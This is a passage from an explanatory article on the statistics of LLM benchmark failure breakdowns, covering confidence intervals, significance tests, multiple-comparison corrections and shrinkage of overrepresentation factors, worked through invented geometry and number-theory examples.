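Failure counts vary when the same questions are rerun, but often less than people expect, because a model tends to fail the same questions each time. Suppose it always fails eight of the 40 geometry questions and has a 50% chance of failing each of another four. It will average ten geometry failures per run, with a standard deviation of 1. If it had a 25% chance of failing every geometry question, it would also average ten, but with a standard deviation of 2.7. The usual formulas are based on the larger spread, so they exaggerate the uncertainty about a rerun. Running the test several times and measuring how much the factor varies gives a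 better estimate.

The larger spread is the right one for new questions, because a new set of 40 might contain more or fewer of the kind the model always fails. Most readers of a breakdown need this larger spread, because they want to know whether the weakness will show up again on new questions.

A reader who labels only some of the failures faces another kind of luck, in which failures happened to be in the sample. Suppose a model has 100 failures, and a reader labels a random 50 and finds hedging in 20 of them, or 40%. The usual margin of error is 13.6 percentage points either way. But the reader has already seen half of the failures, and only the other half can hold surprises. The *finite population correction* allows for this by multiplying the margin by

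√((M − m) / (M − 1))

where M is the number of failures and m the number labelled. Here that is 0.71, which cuts the margin to 9.7 points. If the reader labelled all 100, the margin would be zero. For a sample of one failure in ten, such as the one Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used, the correction is only about 5%.

| What the reader wants to know | What could have been different | Suitable calculation |
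|---|---|---|
| How the model did on this run | Nothing | None |
| How it would do on the same questions again | The model's answers | Repeat the run and measure the spread |
| How it would do on other questions of the same kind | The questions and the answers | Wilson, score or Bayesian interval |
| What all the failures look like, when only some have labels | Which failures the reader labelled | Wilson interval, narrowed by the finite population correction |

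The choice affects how wide the intervals should be. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) splits the variance of a benchmark score (the square of its standard deviation) into parts for the sources of the questions, the questions themselves and the attempts. The parts for sources and questions shrink to zero as a test uses up the available pool, but the part for attempts remains. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 mathematics problems from a pool built on 250 templates, using a different template for each problem. Intervals that ignored the limited size of the pool contained the pool's average score 99% of the time instead of the intended 95%, so they were too wide for estimating that average.

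### An interval for the error share

The simplest way to get an interval for new questions is to treat each of the 24 failures as a draw with an unknown probability of being a geometry question, which is the true error share. The test's writer set the benchmark share at exactly 20%, so dividing both ends of an interval for the error share by 20% gives an interval for the factor.

The *Wilson interval*, named after the statistician who introduced it in 1927, includes every true share that would make the observed count unsurprising. If the true share were 20%, 24 failures would include 4.8 on geometry on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. The ten observed are 2.65 standard deviations above that average. This is more than the 1.96 that a 95% interval allows, so 20% is outside the interval. Solving for the shares at exactly 1.96 standard deviations gives the two limits:

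centre = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = [z / (n + z²)] × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

Here x is the number of failures in the category, n is the total number of failures, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For geometry, the centre is (10 + 1.92) / (24 + 3.84), or 0.428. The half-width is (1.96 / 27.84) × √(5.83 + 0.96), or 0.183. The interval for the error share runs from 24% to 61%, and dividing by 20% gives a factor of 1.2 to 3.1.

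The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell-curve approximation behind Wilson's formula. Its lower limit is the true share that would give a 2.5% chance of 10 or more geometry failures out of 24, and its upper limit is the share that would give a 2.5% chance of 10 or fewer. This guarantees that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true share, but usually more do, and the intervals are wider than necessary. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend it only to people who need the guarantee.

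A *Bayesian interval* starts from a *prior*, which is how plausible each share was before anyone saw the data, and updates it with the observed counts. If every share from 0% to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, 10 geometry failures and 14 others give the beta distribution Beta(11, 15), and the interval is its middle 95%. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, adds half a failure to each count instead of a whole one, which gives Beta(10.5, 14.5).

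| Method, for 10 of 24 failures | Error share | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 21.9% to 61.4% | 1.10 to 3.07 |
| Wilson | 24.5% to 61.2% | 1.22 to 3.06 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 22.1% to 63.4% | 1.11 to 3.17 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 24.4% to 61.3% | 1.22 to 3.07 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 23.8% to 61.4% | 1.19 to 3.07 |

The endpoints differ by about 0.1 between methods, which hardly matters when the interval is nearly 2 wide. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer.

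The Bayesian calculation also gives the probability that the factor is above a given value, which a confidence interval doesn't. With the uniform prior, geometry's true factor has a 99% probability of being above 1, a 90% probability of being above 1.5 and a 59% probability of being above 2. These figures depend on the prior, and a uniform prior gives a lot of weight to large factors. Before any errors are counted, it treats an error share of 80%, which would mean a factor of 4, as equally plausible as a share of 20%.

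### Using the correct answers as well

All these intervals leave out the 176 correct answers. When the correct answers are available, it's more accurate to treat the test as two groups of fixed size, 40 geometry questions and 160 others, each with its own error rate.

The risk ratio, 2.86, is the easier place to start. A ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its errors are lopsided, and statisticians usually work with its natural logarithm. The standard error of the log risk ratio is approximately

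√(1/10 − 1/40 + 1/14 − 1/160) = 0.374

where 10 and 14 are the failures in the two groups and 40 and 160 are the questions. The log of 2.86 is 1.050. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.374 gives 0.316 and 1.784, and undoing the logarithm gives a risk ratio of 1.4 to 6.0. This is the *Katz log interval*.

The formula comes from the *delta method*, which estimates the uncertainty of a calculated quantity from how much it would change if the counts changed slightly. The overrepresentation factor changes less than the risk ratio does, because an additional geometry failure also raises the overall error rate. Its log has a standard error of

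(1 − error share) × 0.374 = 0.583 × 0.374 = 0.218

The log of 2.08 is 0.734, and the same steps give a factor of 1.4 to 3.2.

Taking the logarithm first is important with small counts. Beyene and Moineddin (2005), in *Methods for confidence interval estimation of a ratio parameter*, study the same ratio as the overrepresentation factor. Geographers call it the *location quotient* and usually report it without an interval. In one of the paper's simulations, three areas had 50, 80 and 60 people, and a health outcome affected 2%, 1% and 10% of them. The delta method without logarithms gave the first area an average interval of −0.15 to 1.18, although the ratio can't be negative. A third method, based on profile likelihood, kept the limits positive, at 0.30 to 1.10. But that interval was too narrow, because the middle 95% of the simulated ratios ranged from 0 to 1.69.

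Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, advise against the Katz interval unless each group has at least 75 members, and geometry has only 40 questions. They prefer the *Koopman score interval* for both small and large samples. It includes every risk ratio that would make the observed counts unsurprising, and it recalculates the standard error for each ratio, as Wilson's interval does for each proportion. A computer finds the limits by trial and error. For geometry they are 1.4 and 5.8, close to the Katz limits.

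The two intervals can differ more when a count is very small. Fagerland and colleagues use a trial of adrenaline for children in cardiac arrest, in which 7 of 34 children on the standard dose and 1 of 34 on a high dose were alive after 24 hours, a ratio of 7.0. The Katz interval, 0.91 to 54, includes 1, which would mean the doses are equally good. The Koopman interval, 1.21 to 43, excludes 1, so the result is statistically significant only with the Koopman formula.

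Software packages often offer the *Miettinen–Nurminen interval*, another score method that gives nearly the same limits as Koopman's. *Obtaining Valid Compatibility Intervals for Sequence Symmetry Analyses Utilizing Active Comparators*, a simulation study from drug safety, found that 95.1% of these intervals contained the true value, almost exactly the intended 95%. *Basic contrasts (single stratum)*, a guide to one statistics package, describes an additional skewness correction as essential for risk ratios, because the uncorrected interval tends to lie too close to 1.

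Readers can convert limits for the risk ratio into limits for the factor. With the benchmark share fixed at 20%, each risk ratio corresponds to one factor, so the formula that converts the ratio also converts its limits. The Koopman limits become a factor of 1.3 to 3.0. This method is a good choice when the full table is available, because it keeps the reliability of the score method and its upper limit can never exceed the factor's maximum of 5.

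### Testing whether chance could explain it

Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would put this many failures in geometry. Imagine a pack of 200 cards, 40 of them marked "geometry". Someone shuffles it and deals 24 cards to stand for the failures. The number of geometry cards follows the *hypergeometric distribution*:

P(k geometry cards) = C(40, k) × C(160, 24 − k) / C(200, 24)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. On average, 4.8 of the 24 cards will be geometry, which is the expected count. The probability of exactly ten is 0.0061. The probability of ten or more is 0.0081, or about one deal in 124, and this is the one-sided p-value.

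The test is one-sided because it counts only outcomes with at least as many geometry failures as observed. A two-sided test also counts equally unlikely outcomes in the other direction, here no geometry failures, and gives 0.011. The one-sided test is appropriate if the analyst suspected an excess of geometry failures before seeing the results. Both p-values are too low if the analyst tested many categories and picked geometry because it had the highest factor.

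When counts are small, one or two failures can change the p-value a lot. If nine of the 24 failures had been on geometry, the one-sided p-value would be 0.027, and with eight it would be 0.076. A difference of two questions is enough to turn strong evidence into a result many researchers would dismiss.

A p-value doesn't show how large the effect is, either. In a much larger invented test, 4,000 of the 20,000 questions are on geometry and the model fails 2,400 questions overall, so 480 of the failures would be expected in geometry by chance. If there were 525, the p-value would again be about 0.008, but the factor would be only 1.09, an excess few developers would bother to fix. By contrast, a model with ten failures, four of them in a category with 20% of the questions, has a factor of 2 and a one-sided p-value of 0.12. That result isn't significant, yet the true factor could easily be 3.

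A p-value combines the size of the effect and the amount of data into one number. It's more useful to report "2.1, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.1" than "p = 0.008", because the first shows the size of the effect and its uncertainty separately.

### Why the textbook interval fails

Introductory courses teach a simpler interval, which statisticians call the *Wald interval*:

share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / n)

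The normal-approximation interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve. For 10 of 24 failures it gives 22% to 61%, close to the Wilson interval. But the approximation is guaranteed to be accurate only for large samples, and the formula also estimates the standard error from the same few observations.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (ICML 2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova measured how much this matters for AI benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in total. Because they knew the true accuracies, they could count how often each kind of interval contained them, a proportion called the interval's *coverage*.

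On tests with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so they missed it one and a half times as often as they should have. They also missed it too often on the smaller tests. So did intervals from the *bootstrap*, which resamples the observed results thousands of times to see how much the average varies. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true accuracy about as often as they should have, even on small tests.

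Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which both take a few lines of code. Their Bayesian method for comparing two error rates also works for two categories. An analyst draws a geometry error rate from Beta(11, 31) and an error rate for the other subjects from Beta(15, 147), calculates the factor from the pair, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

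The simulation favours the Bayesian method in one respect, because the method assumes in advance that all accuracies are equally plausible and the simulated accuracies were drawn that way. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of accuracy, including models that were nearly always right. The Bayesian intervals were then somewhat too wide on very small tests, but this problem shrank quickly as the tests grew.

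The 92.5% is also an average, and coverage varies widely around it. Brown and colleagues calculated that with 100 observations, the Wald interval contains a true proportion of 10.6% in 95.2% of samples but a true proportion of 10.7% in only 91.1%. Coverage drops this abruptly because counts are whole numbers. Six successes, which come up about 4% of the time, give an interval that ends at 10.65%, so it contains 10.6% but misses 10.7%. More data doesn't always improve coverage; for a true proportion of 50%, for example, coverage is 95.1% with 17 observations and 91.9% with 40.

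For a failure breakdown, the sample size in these results is the number of failures, not the number of benchmark questions. Suppose there are 24 failures, and a category's true error share is 20%, the same as its benchmark share. The Wald interval contains the true share only 87% of the time, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval. A developer who relied on Wald intervals would wrongly flag about one in eight such categories as overrepresented or underrepresented.

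### Categories with two failures, or none

The Wald interval does worst when a category has very few failures. This table shows what happens when a category with a 20% benchmark share has none of the 24 failures, or two of them:

| Method | 0 of 24: error share | 0 of 24: factor | 2 of 24: error share | 2 of 24: factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 0 to 0 | −2.7% to 19.4% | −0.14 to 0.97 |
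| Wilson | 0% to 13.8% | 0 to 0.69 | 2.3% to 25.8% | 0.12 to 1.29 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 14.2% | 0 to 0.71 | 1.0% to 27.0% | 0.05 to 1.35 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% to 9.8% | 0 to 0.49 | 1.8% to 24.1% | 0.09 to 1.21 |

With no failures in the category, the Wald formula multiplies by a share of zero and gives an interval with no width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails such questions. The bootstrap gives the same result, because resampling 24 failures from other categories can't produce one from this category. With 24 failures in total, the Wald interval also has a negative lower limit, which is impossible, for any category with one, two or three failures.

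The Wald interval for two failures is also misleading at its upper limit, which falls just below a factor of 1 and makes the category appear underrepresented. All the other intervals extend well above 1. Chance alone would leave a category of this size with two or fewer of the 24 failures about 11% of the time, so the low count is weak evidence that the model is good at this category.

These failures also occur on real benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues applied the methods to a 20-question test in which models spell out words using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some Wald intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

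The Jeffreys interval also has a weakness when the observed count is zero, where Brown and colleagues consider its upper limit too low. Their modified version uses the Clopper–Pearson upper limit instead, which is 14.2% here.

There is also a quick method for zero counts, the *rule of three*. If something hasn't happened in n tries, the upper 95% limit for its probability is about 3/n. It comes from asking how large the probability p could be before a run of n tries without the event became surprising:

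(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a count of 0 out of 24 failures, the rule gives an upper limit of 12.5%, and the exact solution is 11.7%. Both are lower than the Clopper–Pearson limit because they allow a 5% risk of error on one side, whereas a two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side.

The rule of three also applies directly to questions. A model that answers all 40 questions in a category correctly could still have an error rate of up to 7.5% on such questions. With only ten questions, the limit is roughly 30% (26% by the exact formula). *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* has one type that had two questions and no failures. For that type, the rule gives an impossible 150%. The exact limit is 78%, so a model could fail most questions of that type and still get both of these right.

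The meaning of a zero count also depends on the category's share of the benchmark. A category with 20% of the questions should have about five of 24 failures, and it would have none by chance in only about one of 200 tests. A category with 5% of the questions should have 1.2 failures, and it would have none in 29% of tests. If this smaller category has no failures, the Wilson interval for its share of failures is 0% to 13.8%, which corresponds to a factor of 0 to 2.8. The model might be unusually good at these questions, or it might fail on them almost three times as often as average.

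### How many failures are enough?

In the next table, the observed factor stays at 2 and the benchmark share at 20%, and only the number of failures changes. The intervals are Wilson intervals.

| Total failures | Failures in the category | Error share | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 12% to 77% | 0.6 to 3.8 |
| 10 | 4 | 17% to 69% | 0.8 to 3.4 |
| 20 | 8 | 22% to 61% | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| 50 | 20 | 28% to 54% | 1.4 to 2.7 |
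| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 200 | 80 | 33% to 47% | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| 400 | 160 | 35% to 45% | 1.8 to 2.2 |

With ten failures, a measured factor of 2 is compatible with the category being slightly underrepresented. With 20, the interval barely excludes 1. Precision improves slowly, because halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many failures. Even with 100 failures, the true factor could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5.

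Someone planning a test can turn the question around and ask how many failures they need to detect a given factor. *Power* is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant result if the effect is real, and researchers often aim for 80%. Write p₀ for the benchmark share and p₁ for the true error share. With a two-sided 5% significance level and a normal approximation, the number of failures needed is

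n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

For a category with a 20% share and a true factor of 2, p₀ is 0.2 and p₁ is 0.4. The formula gives (0.784 + 0.412)² / 0.04, or 36 failures after rounding up.

| Benchmark share | True factor 1.5 | True factor 2 | True factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 674 | 185 | 53 |
| 10% | 316 | 86 | 24 |
| 20% | 137 | 36 | 9 |
| 40% | 48 | 11 | impossible |

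The last entry is impossible because a category with 40% of the questions can't have a factor above 2.5. The smallest numbers are rough because the normal approximation is also poor there. With nine failures, an exact calculation gives a power of 73%.

The invented test's 24 failures are therefore too few to reliably detect overrepresentation in a category of geometry's size unless its true factor is well above 2. The Wilson interval would lie above 1 about two times in three if the true factor were exactly 2, but only 27% of the time if it were 1.5. The interval lies above 1 only when there are at least nine geometry failures, which give an estimated factor of at least 1.88. A study this small that detects a true factor of 1.5 will therefore overestimate it.

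The number of questions needed to get enough failures depends on the error rate. The invented model fails 12% of questions, so getting 36 failures takes about 300 questions. The best models fail about seven of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. At that rate, getting 36 failures would take about 1,000 questions of the same kind, and detecting a factor of 1.5 in a category with a 5% share would take about 19,000. Running the existing 198 questions five times would also produce about 35 failures, but many would be repeats on the same few questions, so they would add much less information than failures on new questions.

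## Why do small categories produce the most extreme factors?

Small categories produce the most extreme factors because one or two failures change their error rates a lot. Suppose that six of the invented test's 200 questions are on number theory. At the overall error rate of 12%, the topic would have 0.72 failures, but failures come in whole numbers, so its factor can't be close to 1. The card-dealing calculation behind Fisher's exact test gives the probability of each result if only chance is at work:

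| Number theory failures, out of 6 questions | Factor | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46% |
| 1 | 1.39 | 39% |
| 2 | 2.78 | 13% |
| 3 or more | 4.17 or higher | 2% |

Two failures are enough to give number theory a higher factor than geometry, which has ten failures and a factor of 2.08. Number theory would have two or more failures by chance about 15% of the time. Geometry would need 14 failures to match number theory's factor, and that would happen by chance in only about one test in 100,000.

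### Small groups at both ends of a ranking

If a category has n questions and a true error rate of p, the standard deviation of its observed error rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With a true rate of 12%, this is 5 percentage points for geometry's 40 questions and 13 points for number theory's six.

Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, blames ignorance of this square-root rule for a series of expensive mistakes. One example is a map of kidney-cancer rates in US counties. The counties with the lowest rates are mostly rural and in the Midwest, South and West, and so are the counties with the highest rates, so the low rates aren't evidence that country living protects people. Both groups have small populations. A county of 100 people with no kidney-cancer deaths has one of the lowest rates in the country, and a single death would give it one of the highest.

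Education reformers made the same mistake with schools. Small schools were unusually common among the best performers, and foundations spent more than a billion dollars on a movement to break up large ones. Wainer and Harris Zwerling looked at 1,662 Pennsylvania schools with fifth-grade scores. Six of the top 50, or 12%, were among the smallest 3% of schools, an overrepresentation factor of 4. But the smallest 3% also included nine of the bottom 50, a factor of 6, and a school's size made almost no difference to its average score.

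A large sample will probably resemble the population it came from, by the law of large numbers. People wrongly expect the same of a small sample, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named belief in the "law of small numbers" in 1971. Kahneman also found that people don't intuitively realise that the proportion of boys among newborns varies more at small hospitals than at large ones.

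A list of the model's best topics will also be mostly small ones, because a six-question topic has no failures 46% of the time even if the model is only average at it.

### Picking the highest factor

Readers of a breakdown rarely choose a category in advance. They usually look down the list and pick the one with the highest factor, which makes an extreme result much more likely. Suppose the invented test has ten topics with six questions each, and the model is exactly average at all of them. Each topic has an 84.7% chance of having fewer than two failures. The chance that this is true of all ten is 0.847 multiplied by itself ten times, or 19%, so at least one topic will have a factor of 2.8 or higher about 80% of the time. (This treats the topics as independent, which is only approximately right, because they share the same 24 failures.)

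The highest of the ten factors would average about 2.8. If someone wrote new questions on that topic, its factor would average 1, because the model was never worse at it. A topic the model really is worse at would also tend to drop, though not all the way to 1, because it reached the top of the list partly through bad luck that doesn't carry over to new questions.

Statisticians call this drop *regression to the mean*, and the exaggeration before it the *winner's curse*. *The shrinkage trilogy* (2020) introduces a paper by Erik van Zwet and Eric Cator whose title links the winner's curse to "the Need to Shrink", that is, to adjust such estimates towards a neutral value. People often invent other explanations for the drop. Wainer describes small hospitals that win praise for exceptional results and then slip back towards average. Commentators then suggest that fame has brought the hospitals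 more patients than they can handle.

Regression to the mean can also make a useless fix look successful. Suppose a developer finds a factor of 2.8 for number theory, adds number theory problems to the training data, and gets a factor of 1.2 on a new test. The factor might have dropped just as far without the extra training. To find out, the developer would have to run the old model on the new test too.

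### Allowing for the number of categories

The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies each p-value by the number of categories tested. Geometry's one-sided p-value is 0.008. If the analyst checked ten categories and picked geometry because it stood out, the corrected p-value is 0.08, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. The correction keeps the probability of at least one false alarm among the ten categories at or below 5%. Without it, that probability could be as high as 40% for ten independent tests.

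The analyst has to count every category checked, including any left out of the published chart. Someone who looked at ten subjects, five answer formats and four difficulty levels has made 19 comparisons, which raises geometry's corrected p-value to 0.15.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged categories. For ten categories and a rate of 5%, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with limits of 0.005, 0.010 and so on, up to 0.050. The procedure flags the last category whose p-value is within its limit and every category before it. Geometry's p-value of 0.008 is above the first limit. But if a second category had a p-value of 0.009, it would be within the second limit, and the procedure would flag both, while Bonferroni would flag neither.

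Bonferroni is the better choice when a false claim would have serious consequences, such as a public statement that a model is weak at geometry. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a developer sorting through dozens of categories who has time to investigate a few false alarms. Geneticists have the same problem when they test which biological categories are overrepresented in a list of genes. Yang, Li and Bickel (2013), in *Empirical Bayes estimation of posterior probabilities of enrichment*, generally prefer to control the false discovery rate because Bonferroni misses too many real patterns.

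Yang and colleagues also warn that the numbers this method gives each category understate the probability that the category is a false alarm. The false discovery rate applies to the list as a whole. On a list with a rate of 10%, the strongest entries may be almost certain to be real, while the weakest may have no more than a 50% chance.

Simple corrections are too strict when the tests overlap. If nearly all the geometry questions contain a diagram and few others do, "geometry" and "contains a diagram" are almost the same test, but Bonferroni counts them as two. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) discusses this problem for comparisons of models or prompts on the same questions. Eight models and five prompts make 40 combinations, and comparing each with every other takes 780 tests, whose results are strongly correlated. Based on simulations, Arawjo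 recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the correlation, for tests with at least 30 questions.

An analyst can apply a similar idea to a failure breakdown. A computer randomly assigns the 24 failures among the 200 questions, calculates a p-value for every category, and records the smallest. After thousands of these shuffles, geometry's corrected p-value is the proportion in which the smallest p-value was 0.008 or lower. Overlapping categories share questions, so their p-values tend to move together, and the method corrects less for them than it would for independent tests.

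### Categories drawn after reading the failures

These corrections require a known number of categories. If the analyst invents the categories after reading the failures, that number is unknown, because it includes the categories the analyst would have invented if different questions had failed.

Suppose the invented test has 20 topics with six questions each, and the model is equally good at all of them. By chance, about three topics will have two or more failures. If three topics have two failures each, an analyst might notice that they all involve shapes or movement and merge them into "spatial reasoning". The merged category has six failures in 18 questions. Its factor is 2.8, the same as for each topic separately, but the p-value has fallen from 0.15 to 0.011. The lower p-value is meaningless because the calculation is valid only if the 18 questions were chosen without looking at the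 results.

Failure modes are especially prone to this problem because people or language models usually derive them from the failures themselves. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested the stability of their categories by rebuilding them under different settings. The categories that went missing were rare, which suggests that a category with only a few failures may be a product of the particular sample.

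Reading the failures is still a good way to come up with categories. To test a category, the analyst should write a definition that someone else can apply without seeing the model's answers, then use it on questions that weren't used to come up with the category.

### Shrinkage

Corrections for multiple tests change the p-value but leave number theory's factor at 2.8. *Shrinkage* changes the factor itself, pulling it towards a neutral value, and pulls harder when there is less data. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, propose a simple version for drug safety and similar searches:

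(observed count + ½) / (expected count + ½)

For number theory, the formula gives 2.5 / 1.22, which lowers the factor from 2.78 to 2.05. For geometry, it gives 10.5 / 5.3, which lowers the factor only from 2.08 to 1.98. The formula also raises factors below 1. If number theory had no failures, its factor would be 0.41 instead of 0.

Adding the halves is like starting with half a failure where half a failure was expected, a ratio of exactly 1. The result is a weighted average of the observed factor and 1, in which the observed factor has a weight of

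expected count / (expected count + ½)

This weight is 59% for number theory and 91% for geometry.

The halves also have a Bayesian interpretation, which *Comparison of Data Mining Methods* describes. The number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. The prior for the true factor is a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to ½, so its average is 1. Updating this prior with the data gives another gamma distribution, whose parameters are the observed count plus ½ and the expected count plus ½. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

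| Invented example | Observed factor | Shrunken factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory (2 failures, 0.72 expected) | 2.78 | 2.05 | 0.34 to 5.3 |
| Geometry (10 failures, 4.8 expected) | 2.08 | 1.98 | 0.97 to 3.3 |

Drug-safety researchers usually report the base-2 logarithm of the shrunken factor, which they call the *information component* (R Documentation's *Information component*, a software package guide). On this scale, 0 means a factor of 1, and 1 means a factor of 2. They typically treat a drug and side effect as a possible signal if the lower end of the interval is above 0. According to *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs*, adding one half prevents a signal based on only one or two reports. By the same interval rule, number theory would need at least four failures out of six to count as a possible signal.

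Geometry narrowly fails the same rule, although its Wilson interval of 1.2 to 3.1 was entirely above 1. The drug-safety interval is wider because it uses the Poisson distribution, which suits events that are rare compared with the total. A single combination of drug and side effect is a tiny fraction of millions of reports, so the total puts almost no limit on its count. But geometry has 10 of the 24 failures. Treating its count as Poisson gives a standard deviation of 3.2, whereas treating it as a share of 24 gives 2.4. The drug-safety formula therefore overstates the uncertainty for a category this large.

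The formula can also shrink a factor too little. Number theory's 2.05 still ranks slightly above geometry's 1.98, although the evidence for geometry is much stronger. Ranking the categories by the lower ends of their intervals puts geometry (0.97) above number theory (0.34).

### Hierarchical models

The half in the formula is the same for every dataset. A *hierarchical model* instead estimates how much to shrink the rates. It assumes that the categories' true error rates vary around a common average, and it estimates both the average and the amount of variation from all the categories together. Each category's estimate is then a compromise between its own error rate and the average. *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (Holsbø and Perduca) applies the same idea to crime rates, moving each town's rate towards the national average by an amount that depends on the town's size. In its simulations,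 the adjusted rates were more accurate overall than the raw ones.

If the categories differ little in their true error rates, an extreme result in a small one is probably luck, and the model shrinks it heavily. Suppose the true rates in the invented test average 12%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In a common version of the model, which uses a beta distribution for the true rates, this is equivalent to giving every category 41 extra questions with an error rate of 12%. That is far more than number theory's six questions but roughly equal to geometry's 40. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the model would add the equivalent of fewer than ten questions to each category.

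| Factor in the invented example | Number theory | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2.78 | 2.08 |
| With added halves | 2.05 | 1.98 |
| Hierarchical, true rates vary by 10 points | 1.69 | 1.87 |
| Hierarchical, true rates vary by 5 points | 1.23 | 1.53 |

Both hierarchical versions rank geometry above number theory. They also give both categories lower factors than the added halves do, because they assume the categories vary less from one another.

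Ten categories and 24 failures provide little information about how much the true rates vary. Drug-safety researchers have the same problem with small datasets. *Comparison of Data Mining Methods* explains that they usually avoid one well-known method of this type for such data because its estimates of the prior are unstable. The paper also describes a simpler method with a fixed prior. A developer with few failures could show the results for several plausible amounts of variation, as the table does.

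With more data, hierarchical models can do more than correct a ranking. *pvEBayes* (2025), a software package for drug safety, gives a full probability distribution for each factor, so an analyst can distinguish a true factor of about 1.5 from one of about 4, even when both are clearly above 1. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* describes a model that estimates each side effect partly from data about medically similar ones. In a mathematics test, the estimate for a small topic such as trigonometry could similarly draw on the results for geometry.

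### Real weaknesses in rare categories

These methods can hide real weaknesses. Suppose the model would fail half of all number theory questions, more than four times its overall error rate. With a Bonferroni correction for ten categories, the result would be statistically significant only if the model failed at least four of the six questions in the sample, which would happen 34% of the time. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would leave number theory out. If a small category covers something important, such as drug doses in a medical test, missing a weakness there could be worse than a false alarm.

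Shrinkage creates a bias of its own, because it turns the excess of small samples among the extremes into a shortage. Gelman and Price (1999) demonstrate this in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in American homes. Surveyors had tested between 1 and 261 homes in each of 274 counties. Gelman and Price calculated a county's chance of being highlighted on a map that highlights about a tenth of the counties, assuming that true radon levels are unrelated to the number of homes tested. A county with one tested home has a 20% chance on a map of raw averages but only a 2% chance on a map of shrunken averages. For a county with 100 tested homes, the chances are 7% and 13%.

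Ranking by statistical significance also favours large samples, where even trivial differences can be significant. Gelman and Price suggest instead having a computer repeatedly draw a plausible true value for every county and map each set of draws. A county with no data would then appear in the top tenth on one map in ten. The analyst of a failure breakdown could similarly report how often each category ranks among the worst across many draws. A small category with two failures would stay visible without automatically ranking first.

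The better answer to the objection is to treat the top categories as leads and test the most interesting ones on new questions. A developer doesn't need a significant result to justify writing more number theory problems. The uncorrected factors are useful at this stage, as long as nobody presents them as findings.

Drug-safety researchers routinely check whether a pattern recurs in other data. *Robust discovery of local patterns* (2012) describes a search of more than six million reports in a World Health Organization database for links between drugs and side effects that appear in only part of the data, such as reports from one period. More than half of the links from a naive search were spurious. The researchers then used more cautious intervals and kept only the links that appeared in at least one additional part of the data. This left 14,600 links, of which an estimated 2.2% were spurious.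 Because the researchers made both changes together, the improvement can't be attributed to repetition alone.

A second dataset provides weaker confirmation if it overlaps with the first. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders*, found 42 drugs with a signal for bone disease in an American database and 97 in the WHO's, and kept the 33 that appeared in both. But the WHO's database includes American reports, so some of the same cases probably contributed to both results. Rerunning a model on the original six number theory questions is also weak confirmation, since the topic may have stood out only because those six happened to be unusually hard for the model.

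Suppose the developer writes 40 new number theory questions instead. If the model fails them at the overall rate of 12%, it will fail about five on average, and the chance of nine or more failures is only 4%. If the original factor of 2.8 was right, the true error rate is 33%, and the chance of nine or more failures is 95%. The developer chose this category before seeing the new results, so the p-value needs no correction for the ten categories originally searched. The estimate should come from the 40 new questions alone, since adding the original six would bring back some of the luck that put number theory at the top. The new questions should also be about as hard as the old ones, and the developer shouldn't select them based on whether the model gets them wrong.

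## What if the failures are not independent?

Failures on closely related questions, or on repeated attempts at one question, provide less information than the same number of unrelated failures. The intervals and p-values for geometry assumed that the 24 failures were independent, meaning that failing one geometry question made the model no more likely to fail another. If this assumption is wrong, 2.08 may still be the best estimate of the factor, but it is much less certain.

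Suppose a program generated the invented test from 40 question templates, eight of them on geometry, by filling in the names and numbers in each template five different ways. Suppose also that the ten geometry failures are all five versions of two templates, and that the other 14 failures come from three templates on other topics. The model has then failed five templates, two of them on geometry. If chance alone decided which five templates it failed, two or more would be on geometry 26% of the time. The same calculation for 24 separate failures gave 0.8%.

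### The design effect

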